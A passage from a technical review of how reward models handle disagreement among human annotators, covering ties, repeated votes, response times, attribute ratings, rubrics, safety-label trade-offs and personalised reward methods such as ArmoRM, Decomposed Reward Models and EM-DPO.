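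| A real but unsettled view | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good |

These proportions cover only large changes in score, and they depend on the researchers' reading of each case. The categories still call for different responses. Collecting more votes won't reveal a preference about greetings if nobody has one. The person who scored the Kanye answer may have found it balanced one day and evasive another, which resembles inner conflict more than carelessness.

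Wording can have a similar effect. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of differently worded prompts with the same meaning. The ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Noise that cancelled out wouldn't have these effects. The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better, though. An annotator who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so such a filter may favour strict raters over thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves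 the resulting reward models.

### How many answers it takes

Saravanan and colleagues use thresholds for α and τ to choose among three remedies. If α is high, they ask further. If α is low but τ is high, they personalise, and if both are low, they average out the noise. They check α first because a large share of ties suggests that the question itself needs attention.

They also calculate how much data is sufficient for the rule to choose correctly. For a single pair, with τ and α each at least 0.1 away from their thresholds and a 5% chance of error, the bounds are about 15,300 repeated votes, 61,300 single votes and 960 votes with a tie button. The tie button needs far fewer because it measures α directly, while τ must be calculated from two other estimates.

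These bounds are conservative because they must hold for every possible population. An ordinary standard-error calculation suggests that about 400 people voting twice, plus enough single votes to estimate μ precisely, would usually give an estimate of τ within 0.1 of its true value. That is still a hundred times as many people as the four annotators who judged each pair in MultiPref.

Developers therefore have to pool evidence across pairs. The formula for τ/2 also holds for averages, so five annotators voting twice on each of 200 refusal pairs would provide 1,000 repeats for estimating the average τ across those pairs. The average can mislead if the pairs differ. An average of 0.4 could mean moderate disagreement on every pair, or a τ of 0.8 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

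Squaring an average of a few votes overstates μ², so subtracting it from the repeat data makes the estimate of τ too low. With n single votes, the error is (1 − μ²)/n. For an evenly split pair with four votes, that is 0.25, and pooling more such pairs won't remove it. Saravanan and colleagues give a corrected formula, and comparing the two disagreement rates directly also avoids the problem.

They tested the rule in the simulation where single votes alone had done about as well as guessing, adding between 2 and 64 answers of each richer kind to every question. With repeats alone, the rule found the questions that called for personalising but classified hidden ties as noise. With the tie button alone, it found the hidden ties but classified lasting disagreement as noise. It reliably identified all three only with both. The simulated people behaved exactly as the theory assumes, and the values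 of τ and α were far from the thresholds, so this checked the mathematics more than it tested the method. Even perfect estimates of τ and α would leave Ana and Ben in the same category as Cara and Dan.

### Strength of preference

A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" helps a developer decide which splits deserve attention. When people split evenly but everyone has only a slight preference, those who don't get their favourite lose little. If both sides call their favourite much better, many people will be unhappy with either response.

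Slight preferences are also less reliable. After measuring how often people reversed them within three days, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the "much better" choices. This gives a cleaner test but leaves out cases where people were close to indifferent or torn, which a developer would need to tell the two apart.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses preference strength to train reward models. It sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. It uses only the order, so it doesn't matter whether "much better" means twice or ten times as much as "slightly better". Where annotators differ in how they use a scale or how fast they work, it sorts each annotator's comparisons separately.

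One study tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. Stated strength improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which could easily be chance. Response time did poorly. Agreement among the four annotators improved accuracy by 3.0 points, and training with this signal matched ordinary training while using about 30% fewer pairs.

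Agreement between annotators is a risky measure of preference strength when they want different things. A 2–2 split counts as one of the weakest preferences, even if all four annotators feel strongly. The better benchmark score may come partly from learning less from contested pairs. This helps on questions with a widely accepted answer, but it hides disputes like the one between Cara and Dan.

Strength can't reveal why people disagree either, since Mia and Noah prefer their favourites by exactly as much as Ana and Ben do.

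### Response time

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, and a website can record the time at no extra cost to the annotator. The usual account is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. Evidence builds up at an average rate v, equal to the difference in utility, with random noise on top. When the total reaches b the person chooses the first response, and when it reaches −b the person chooses the second. It follows that

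P(first response) = σ(2bv) and average time = b × tanh(bv) / v.

Without the response times, this is the Bradley-Terry model, and both *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) build on that link. The times also show how strong a preference is. With b = 0.5, an indifferent annotator takes 0.25 units of time on average, and one with a utility gap of 4 takes 0.12. A population split evenly between gaps of +4 and −4 would therefore vote 50–50, like an indifferent one, but in about half the time.

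Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together reveal the population's average utility gap, even if each person votes once and anonymously. This would solve the problem of a minority being outvoted despite having more at stake. For example, if 30% of people prefer one option by 4 points and 70% prefer the other by 1, the minority loses the vote. But the minority answers in about half the time, and weighting the votes by their times gives the correct average, 0.5 points in favour of the minority's option.

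Their proof assumes that b, the amount of evidence a person needs before choosing, is the same for everyone. If b varied, an annotator who double-checks each answer would look nearly indifferent. Reading time also has to be separated from deciding time, and may far exceed it for long responses. Their tests on real data used a study of choices between money sooner and money later, which take little reading. In MultiPref, annotators also gave preference strengths, category ratings and justifications, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work obscured any link between time and preference.

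Slow answers are as ambiguous as ties. Jo's decisiveness is the same for the two paraphrases as for the dose and the referral, so the drift-diffusion model predicts equally slow answers for both pairs. In practice she might pick a paraphrase at once because the choice makes no difference, and then, under the model, her indifference would look like a strong preference.

### Choosing among three responses

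Choices among three responses can show how weights are spread across a population, including whether some people's weights are negative. For example, the responses could be a refusal, one that half complies and one that fully complies, with compliance of 0, 0.5 and 1 and no other differences. In the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its utility. In one population, nobody might care about compliance, while in another, half the people might have a weight of 4 on it and half a weight of −4.

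| Population | Refusal | Half complies | Fully complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half with a weight of 4, half with −4 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

Pairwise votes don't distinguish these populations. With three options, however, the opposed population avoids the middle one, because people who want more compliance and people who want less each have an option they prefer.

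Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 economics theorem by Fox and colleagues. With unlimited data, one choice among three from each anonymous person is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights. A developer could then tell a population of Anas and Bens, whose weights are all positive, from one of Caras and Dans. The developer couldn't do this with ties, repeated questions or preference strengths, however many they collected.

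The theorem assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known attributes and that choices follow the three-way formula. The attributes must vary enough, and independently enough, to separate their effects, so the theorem doesn't apply to a dataset in which every accurate response is also long. People's weights must be unrelated to which responses they see, which fails if users choose their own prompts. Extreme weights must also be rare enough for the averages of the weight distribution to determine that distribution.

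The first of these assumptions fails if some annotators have a preferred amount of compliance. Suppose about a quarter of annotators always chose the half-compliant response because they liked it best, and the rest were split evenly between weights of 4 and −4. Each response would again get a third of the choices, so this divided population would look indifferent on these three responses.

Weak preferences also take a lot of data to detect. With weights of 0.8 and −0.8, like Cara's and Dan's, the middle response gets 31.6% of the choices instead of 33.3%, and a developer would need about 3,000 choices to distinguish that difference from chance. Each choice also takes more work, because the annotator has to read three responses.

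Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with three personality types, two of which had exactly opposite preferences. Each person made one choice between phrases. The researchers trained an algorithm to sort people into types, using either two-way or three-way choices.

| Personality type | Two-way choices | Three-way choices | Types known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of the opposed types | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
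| Second of the opposed types | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third type | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

The percentages show how often the best-matching model correctly predicted that type's preferences. Three-way choices helped with the opposed types, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the models that were given each person's type remained.

A developer could instead collect many two-way choices from each person. If the comparisons are varied enough, they determine that person's weights without a third option, but more attributes require more comparisons. Both approaches also require each response's scores on every attribute, which votes and ties don't provide.

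## Rating each attribute separately

To find out why Ana and Ben vote differently, a developer can ask them to score every response on a list of attributes, as well as say which response they prefer. The developer can then work out which attributes drive each person's choices.

### How annotators rate attributes

Nvidia released some of the best-known public data of this kind. In *HelpSteer* (2023), one annotator rated each response on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept these attributes in *HelpSteer2* but had at least three annotators score each response on every attribute from 0 to 4. If the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated the response.

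The table gives the coefficient of agreement between annotators for each attribute, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The last column shows how closely each attribute's scores follow the scores for helpfulness.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
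| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer2, people agreed no better about specific attributes than about helpfulness, while in *JudgeProfile* they nearly always agreed about single attributes. One reason may be that *JudgeProfile* asked which of two responses had more of an attribute, while HelpSteer2 asked for a score. HelpSteer2's coherence scores also varied little, averaging 3.64 out of 4, which can lower this kind of agreement coefficient.

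Wang, Dong and colleagues interpret the low correlation for verbosity as a sign that length had less influence on annotators than in the first HelpSteer, where the correlation was 0.26. But a correlation near zero could also mean that some annotators like long responses and others like short ones, or that most prefer a medium length. Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found in HelpSteer2, so some annotators probably cared about length. Telling these possibilities apart requires analyzing each annotator's choices separately.

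### From ratings to a reward

An attribute-decomposed reward model predicts a score for each attribute and then combines the scores. To build one from HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues gave a language model a final layer with five outputs, one per attribute. They trained it with a regression loss, the squared difference between each predicted score and the annotators' score. They then combined three of the outputs with fixed weights:

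reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the attribute weights that best separated good from bad responses on prompts from RewardBench, which gave complexity and verbosity zero weight. The weights therefore don't describe any particular annotator.

Fixed weights are too rigid for a model that has to handle both maths problems and dangerous requests. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) let the weights depend on the prompt. Their model, ArmoRM, is trained on ratings from eight datasets to predict 19 attributes. A smaller network, called a gate, uses the prompt to give each attribute a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to 1. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on ordinary pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, while keeping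 the rest of the model fixed.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built from and 89.3 for a HelpSteer2 model about 40 times its size. Some of the gain may come from the extra training data. Users can also see which attributes contributed to an ArmoRM score.

However, the gate has no information about the user, so it gives Ana and Ben the same weights on the same prompt. It also can't give Dan a negative weight on compliance. A developer could use ArmoRM's attribute scores to study disagreement, but the gate's weights are a single compromise across all users.

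Later Nvidia datasets put less emphasis on attributes. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on all five HelpSteer2 attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model scored slightly higher on RewardBench (93.0 against 92.4). For the much larger *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with 40,476 samples, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected an overall preference and a short written reason but no attribute ratings. Omitting the ratings makes sense for predicting which response most people prefer, but it gives developers less information about why people disagree.

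### Rubrics

Attribute scoring has continued in a different form, the rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. Some rubrics use scores on broad dimensions, as HelpSteer does, and others use a series of yes-or-no questions. An AI judge usually does the scoring.

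Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. One version of their reward is

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria),

with a weight of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. In another version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single score. A model trained this way scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote criteria for. Training on a judge's plain 1–10 rating gave 23.9%, and letting the judge compare each response to the reference answer gave 31.7%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well than criteria written for each prompt. A developer trying to explain split votes may likewise need different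 attributes for different kinds of prompt.

Choosing the weights is difficult. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of two answers about the capital of France. One correctly names Paris, and the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. If those are the only criteria and they count equally, the wrong answer wins by 2 to 1. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights for essential and optional criteria, the correct answer wins by 1.0 to 0.6, but four optional extras would reverse the result. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem by rewarding the same quality twice.

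Importance ratings alone don't show how much each criterion affects a comparison, because that effect is the criterion's weight times the difference in scores. A minor criterion with large differences can outweigh a major one with small differences. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared a benchmark's importance weights with equal weights. The benchmark's weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. People who rate the importance of criteria, as in *CoVal*, may also give numbers that don't match the trade-offs they make when choosing.

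### Finding each person's weights

A developer can estimate weights from choices instead. The diagnosis has four steps:

1. Ask each annotator to rate both responses on every attribute and to choose a favourite, over many pairs.
2. When two annotators split, subtract the second response's ratings from the first's and compare the differences between annotators.
3. If the differences don't match, find out why the annotators see the responses differently.
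4. If the differences do match, estimate each annotator's weights from all their choices and compare the signs.

Subtracting the ratings in step 2 reduces the effect of one person marking more strictly than another. Differences in strictness can account for a lot of disagreement. In *Autorubric* (2026), two AI judges each applied 931 criteria to the output of three AI systems, giving 2,793 verdicts each. They disagreed on 600 of these, and the same judge was more lenient in 75% of those cases.

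Step 3 detects disagreements about the facts. Omar has the same weights as Ana, but he thinks response A contains an error, so he gives it 0.4 for accuracy instead of 0.9. On his ratings, A is worth 0.38 and B is worth 0.56, so he votes for B, as Ben does. Personalising the model for Omar would be a mistake. The developer should check whether A contains an error and, if it does, correct it.

Step 4 uses logistic regression, which is the Bradley-Terry model with attributes in place of a single score:

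P(choosing the first response) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences in attribute ratings, the w's are the person's weights, and b accounts for any habit of favouring the first or second response. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

Suppose everyone's weights are ten times the values used so far, which makes their votes fairly consistent. The table shows how often each person would choose the first response.

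| First response compared with the second | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate by 0.4 | 96% | 77% | – | – |
| Briefer by 0.5 | 73% | 97% | – | – |
| A compared with B | 90% | 9% | – | – |
| More compliant by 0.5 | – | – | 98% | 2% |
| Clearer by 0.5 | – | – | 73% | 73% |

Ana's and Ben's votes on A and B conflict, but both usually choose the more accurate response when brevity is equal and the briefer one when accuracy is equal. The regression gives both of them positive weights on accuracy and brevity, in a ratio of 4 to 1 for Ana and 3 to 7 for Ben, so they differ in how much weight they give each attribute. Cara and Dan both prefer clearer responses but are opposed on compliance, where their weights have opposite signs. A weight close to zero would suggest indifference if there were enough votes to rule out a modest preference in either direction.

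The developer should compare the signs and ratios of the weights, because their overall size depends partly on how consistently a person votes. If Ana became careless, all her weights would shrink, but she would still care four times as much about accuracy as about brevity.

Weaker preferences take more votes to detect. Ana chooses the briefer response 73% of the time when accuracy is equal, and a test would need about 35 such pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing her choices from coin-tossing. About 1,000 people produced HelpSteer2, or a few dozen pairs each, and those pairs have to cover every attribute. Any two annotators also rarely rated the same samples. A developer planning to use this test would do better to hire fewer people, have each of them judge more pairs, and give them many pairs in common.

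### Two labels and one overall vote

Safety datasets show most clearly how an overall vote can hide a trade-off. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgments in separate datasets, which makes it impossible to see how the two standards conflict on a given pair. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences for the same pair, along with an overall preference.

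In one example, a user asks how to break into a government database. Both responses describe phishing and are unsafe. Annotators judged the first more helpful and the second less harmful. An overall vote for either response would hide this trade-off. In another example, a user wants to bribe an official. One response explains how, while the other warns of the consequences and recommends a lawyer. Annotators judged the second response both more helpful and less harmful.

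With all three answers from the same person, a developer can learn something from each combination.

| More helpful | More harmless | Overall vote | What the vote suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | First | Nothing about the balance between the two |
| First | Second | First | Helpfulness mattered more on this pair |
| First | Second | Second | Harmlessness mattered more on this pair |
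| First | First | Second | A negative weight, a missing attribute or a mistake |

In this kind of data, the labels for different attributes often favour different responses. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such trade-offs in 53.83% of pairs in BeaverTails, an earlier dataset related to PKU-SafeRLHF. In HelpSteer, the figure was 11.86% with three attributes and 17.94% with five. People may still agree on how to resolve these trade-offs.

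People agree somewhat more when they rate each attribute separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) report agreement of 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% on a single overall preference. If people disagreed only because they weighted helpfulness and safety differently, they would agree almost completely on each attribute. They still disagreed about a third of the time, so many of the splits probably come from different readings of the responses or careless answers.

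The PKU-SafeRLHF labels are limited evidence about individual people. GPT-4 supplied recommended labels and analysis to the annotators, which may have made them agree more than they otherwise would have. The harmlessness label also shows only which of two responses is safer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used an AI classifier to check 43,452 pairs from the dataset and found that the preferred response was itself unsafe in 82.2% of them. In those pairs, the annotator may have found neither response acceptable. Ji and colleagues also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, which helps identify these cases.

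"Helpfulness" can hide a trade-off too. The PKU-SafeRLHF instructions tell annotators to put accuracy first, then consider how informative and concise a response is. Ben would have to mark A as more helpful than B even though he prefers B. The instructions make the labels more consistent by settling in advance what Ana and Ben disagree about.

Developers who merge the helpfulness and harmlessness labels also have to decide how to trade one off against the other. A baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) chooses the more helpful response if both are harmless and otherwise follows the harmlessness label. This rule may be reasonable, but a model trained on the merged labels can't show how people would have made the trade-off. Keeping the rewards separate during training avoids merging the labels in advance.

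### When overall impressions colour the ratings

People often can't judge one attribute without being swayed by their opinion of the whole response, though the diagnosis assumes they can. This is known as the halo effect, in which an overall impression tends to raise or lower the ratings of every attribute.

Suppose Dan dislikes a response because it complies. He may also give it a low score for clarity, even though it is as clear as the refusal he prefers. If he does this often, his clarity scores will predict his votes, and the regression will attribute to clarity some votes that were about compliance. His weight on compliance will look smaller than it is, or even close to zero. The developer might also conclude at step 3 that Cara and Dan disagree about which response is clearer, and miss their opposition.

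A strong halo effect would produce the correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, but so would annotators judging correctness carefully and caring about little else. Wang, Dong and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, arguing that factual accuracy mattered more because nearly all the responses were coherent. The low correlation for verbosity suggests that overall impressions didn't affect every rating equally. But we can't tell from these correlations how large the halo effect was, because the same people rated the attributes and helpfulness together.

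A better test would have one group rate the attributes and another group choose between the responses. If the weights estimated from the second group's choices were similar whether they were based on the first group's ratings or the second group's own, the halo effect would be a minor problem. Researchers could also change one attribute, for example by cutting repetition from a response, and check whether the correctness ratings change too.

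Clear instructions may help annotators rate each attribute separately. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) tells annotators to ignore safety when they score helpfulness, and a bare refusal gets 0 out of 3 however appropriate it is. In principle, this keeps moral approval out of the helpfulness score. A high helpfulness score therefore doesn't imply that the annotator wanted the user to get that response.

The regression should leave out overall helpfulness. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the difference between two responses' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the overall preference. A regression that included helpfulness would predict the votes very well, but it would leave little for the other attributes to explain and would only show that people choose the response they find more helpful.

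### Correlated and missing attributes

Attributes that rise and fall together are hard to separate even when people rate them perfectly. If the differences on two attributes have a correlation of ρ, estimating either weight to a given precision takes about 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many pairs as it would if the differences were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.94, that is about nine times as many. Choosing or writing pairs in which one attribute changes and the other doesn't usually takes less work than collecting nine times as many votes.

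Length is a common culprit. Most of ArmoRM's attributes had a high correlation with verbosity, so a model with only positive weights would favour long responses. Wang, Xiong and colleagues corrected each attribute score by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity score

Each attribute has its own verbosity penalty, λ, set so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. This prevents a high score for truthfulness, for example, from being partly a reward for length. But it may also lower the scores of longer answers that are better because they contain more. The penalty is also the same for everyone, so it can't reflect that Hana wants 150 words and Ivan wants 250.

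A missing attribute can make a difference in weights look like opposition. In another version of Cara and Dan's disagreement, both value helpfulness and harmlessness, but Cara's weights are (0.9, 0.1) and Dan's are (0.2, 1.0). Every compliant response in the data is helpful and harmful, at (1, 0), and every refusal is unhelpful and harmless, at (0, 1). Going from a refusal to compliance changes Cara's utility by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and Dan's by 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. A developer who rated only compliance would find the same opposed weights that Cara and Dan had in the earlier version.

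This time, a response that helps without causing harm would suit both Cara and Dan. Cara values a response at (1, 1) at 1.0, compared with 0.9 for the compliant response, and Dan values it at 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the refusal. Adding harmlessness to the list wouldn't be enough to reveal this if helpful responses were always harmful, because the regression couldn't separate the two weights. The data must include some responses that are both helpful and harmless, or neither.

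If the regression predicts a person's votes badly but they give the same answers when asked again, the list may be missing an attribute that matters to them. Some methods look for attributes in the votes, without ratings. *RLBFF* (2025) instead extracts yes-or-no principles, such as whether code is readable, from annotators' written feedback.

### What developers throw away

Detailed ratings are expensive. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 annotators per response, so each pair required about 34 scores, and at least two people then reviewed each annotation. AI judges can score attributes much more cheaply. A practical compromise is to have AI judges score the attributes that people agree about and have people make the overall choices, since those choices reveal a person's weights. Human raters would still need to check a sample of the AI scores.

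Developers who pay for detailed ratings often discard the ones that would explain why annotators disagree. Wang, Dong and colleagues removed about half of the HelpSteer2 annotations. They kept ratings from the three annotators who agreed most on each sample, and dropped about 10% of samples because the helpfulness scores still differed too much. Their data vendor also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. This filtering surely removed some careless work, but Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can also differ because of subjectivity or individual preferences. Under the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, a question is likewise unmarkable if the choice depends only on personal preference.

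*HelpSteer2-Preference* and *HelpSteer3-Preference* combine several annotators' scores into one similarly. Annotators score each pair from −3, if the first response is much better, to 3, if the second is. The researchers keep the three closest scores, discard the pair if those scores are more than 2 points apart, and round the average to a whole number.

| Original scores | Scores kept | Result |
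|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, −2, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −2 | −2: the first response is better |
| −3, 2, 3 | −3, 2, 3 | Pair discarded |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 0: not used to train the reward model |

In the first row, two of the five annotators strongly preferred the second response, but the final label does not reflect their votes. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, removing outlying scores and the most divisive pairs raised the agreement coefficient from 0.489 to 0.843, and removing pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. The two higher figures cover only the votes left after filtering, so they are weak evidence of how much the original annotators agreed.

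Rubric-based training can lose disagreement in the same way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests a method in which two AI judges score each response, and responses whose scores are too far apart are left out of training. This protects the language model from unreliable rewards, but it also removes responses that the judges score differently because they have different standards.

Averaging the attribute ratings can also hide disagreement between annotators. If half of them give a response 4 for correctness because they missed an error, and the other half give it 0 because they found it, the average is 2, the same as for a response that everyone considers mediocre. To keep these cases distinguishable, a developer can train on filtered averages but store every original rating and vote, with an anonymous code for the annotator who gave it.

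## Inferring attributes and personal weights from votes

Most preference datasets contain prompts, responses and votes but no attribute ratings. A developer can look for attributes by comparing the responses people chose with the ones they rejected. If the data record who cast each vote, the developer can also estimate how much each person cares about those attributes. If the votes are anonymous, the developer needs new votes from a person to estimate that person's weights.

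### Principal components as rewards

A reward model converts each response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer adds these up with fixed weights to produce a score. Ordinary training fits one set of weights for everybody. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, extract many sets of weights from the same binary votes. Their Decomposed Reward Models take five steps:

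1. Run every response through an existing model to get its embedding, φ.
2. For each vote, calculate the difference z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected).
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction in which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on.
4. Treat each direction v as a separate reward, which scores a response as v · φ.
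5. Collect a few votes from a new person, check how well each reward predicts them, and combine the rewards, with more weight on the better predictors.

In the last step, a reward's weight is proportional to e^(−L), where L is its average Bradley-Terry loss on the person's votes. These weights can't be negative, and PCA doesn't determine which way a direction points, so Luo and colleagues note that both v and −v need considering. If v scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one in each of a person's votes, its loss is 0.31 and the loss of −v is 1.31, so v gets 2.7 times as much weight. For a person with the opposite taste, −v gets the larger weight. To learn the sign of a person's preference, a developer has to include both v and −v and compare their weights.

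Luo and colleagues applied PCA to 550,000 pairs, some with human votes and some with votes from GPT models, and kept the top 100 components. They tested how well the combined reward predicted preferences on two benchmarks, fitting the weights to 5 votes per category in RPR, which has categories such as humour and scientific rigour, and 15 in RewardBench.

| Base model and benchmark | One trained reward | 100 random directions | 100 principal components |
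|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B, RPR | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama3-8B, RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

The middle column gives the better of two ways of drawing random directions. With Gemma-2B, random directions account for about 70% of the improvement on each benchmark, so much of the benefit comes from using a few votes to choose among many directions. The "users" were benchmark categories, so the results don't show how well five votes capture a real person's mixed tastes.

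The components need not match attributes that people would recognise. With Gemma-2B, the same component scored highest on user-friendliness (79.8%, in a tie) and on humour (96.4%), so it can't represent just one of them. Luo and colleagues didn't examine every component to find out what it represents.

The votes have little influence on the components. PCA works with products of the numbers in z, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes z to −z, which leaves those products the same. The votes affect the components only through the average difference, which PCA subtracts at the start. The components therefore mainly describe how the responses differ, and information about what a person wants comes from the votes in step 5.

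### A few directions for everyone

Determining a person's weights on all 2,048 numbers in a Gemma-2B embedding would take at least 2,048 varied comparisons. Low-rank personal reward models avoid this by assuming that everyone's weights combine the same few directions in different amounts. With 1,000 annotators and ten shared directions, the developer has to estimate 20,480 numbers for the directions and 10,000 for the people, instead of about 2 million separate weights.

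Decomposed Reward Models also have this structure, but they use PCA to fix the directions before learning anyone's personal weights. A low-rank model can instead learn the directions and personal weights together, so it finds the directions that best explain why people vote differently. This requires knowing which votes came from the same person.

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, compared training with and without annotator identities. They used simulated robots and vehicles, and each simulated user cared about one objective, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. Both versions apply PCA to differences between chosen and rejected behaviour and keep each component in both directions. The anonymous version learns its embedding from the behaviour alone, while the other uses identities to place behaviours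 close together if the same annotator preferred them.

| Test | One shared reward | Anonymous votes | Votes with identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with four goals: votes predicted | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid robot: votes predicted | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen with four tasks: votes predicted | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |
| Kitchen with four tasks: task completed | 0.0% | 4.6% | 66.1% |

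Anonymous votes were enough to predict a new user's choices in some settings, but in the kitchen, a robot trained on the resulting reward almost never did what the user wanted. The method learns a set of directions from the crowd's votes and gets each new user's weights from that user's own votes. It never estimates how many people in the crowd hold each preference, so its good predictions don't contradict the proof that anonymous binary votes can't identify opposed types.

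### Sorting annotators into types

Another way to share information between people is to assume that they belong to a small number of types. EM-DPO, from Chidambaram and colleagues, doesn't know anyone's type in advance. It starts with a rough grouping and alternates between two steps:

- **Assign people to types.** For each annotator, multiply each type's share of the population by the probability that its model gives to all the annotator's votes. Rescale the results to add up to 1.
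- **Retrain the models.** Update each type's share, then train its language model on everyone's votes, counting each annotator in proportion to the probability that they belong to that type.

Suppose there are two equally common types, one that votes like Ana and one that votes like Ben, with weights ten times their original size. Someone who chooses A over B has a 91% chance of being Ana's type, since Ana would make that choice 90% of the time and Ben 9%. If the same person then prefers the briefer of two equally accurate responses, the probability falls only to 88%, because a choice that both types usually make does little to distinguish them.

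Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated users whose answers followed opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each user answered 32 questions. Averaged over the four countries, EM-DPO's best model for each country predicted 73.5% of preferences correctly, compared with 73.0% for a single model for all users and 74.0% for separate models trained with the countries known. EM-DPO separated chosen from rejected answers by wider margins than the single model, but the small difference in accuracy suggests that the four populations agreed on many questions, or at least that knowing a user's type rarely changed the predicted answer.

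The developer has to choose the number of types, and the result can depend on the initial grouping. Chidambaram and colleagues also acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously. A population spread evenly between Ana's weights and Ben's would still be sorted into two types if the developer chose two.

Finding two types doesn't show how they disagree, since Ana and Ben would form two types and so would Cara and Dan. Each type is a language model, with no list of attribute weights to inspect. The developer can instead have both models score pairs of responses that differ in one attribute, such as an accurate answer and the same answer with an error. If both models give higher scores to accurate responses and to shorter ones, the types probably differ in how much weight they give each attribute.

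### How a change of axes creates opposition

In a model with two shared directions, a person's votes depend on

k₁(v₁ · z) + k₂(v₂ · z),

where k₁ and k₂ are the personal weights. If a developer rotates v₁ and v₂ and adjusts k₁ and k₂ to match, every predicted vote stays the same. The signs of the personal weights may change, however. The table describes Ana and Ben on the original axes and on axes rotated by 45°.

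| | Accuracy | Brevity | Accuracy plus brevity | Accuracy minus brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.28 |

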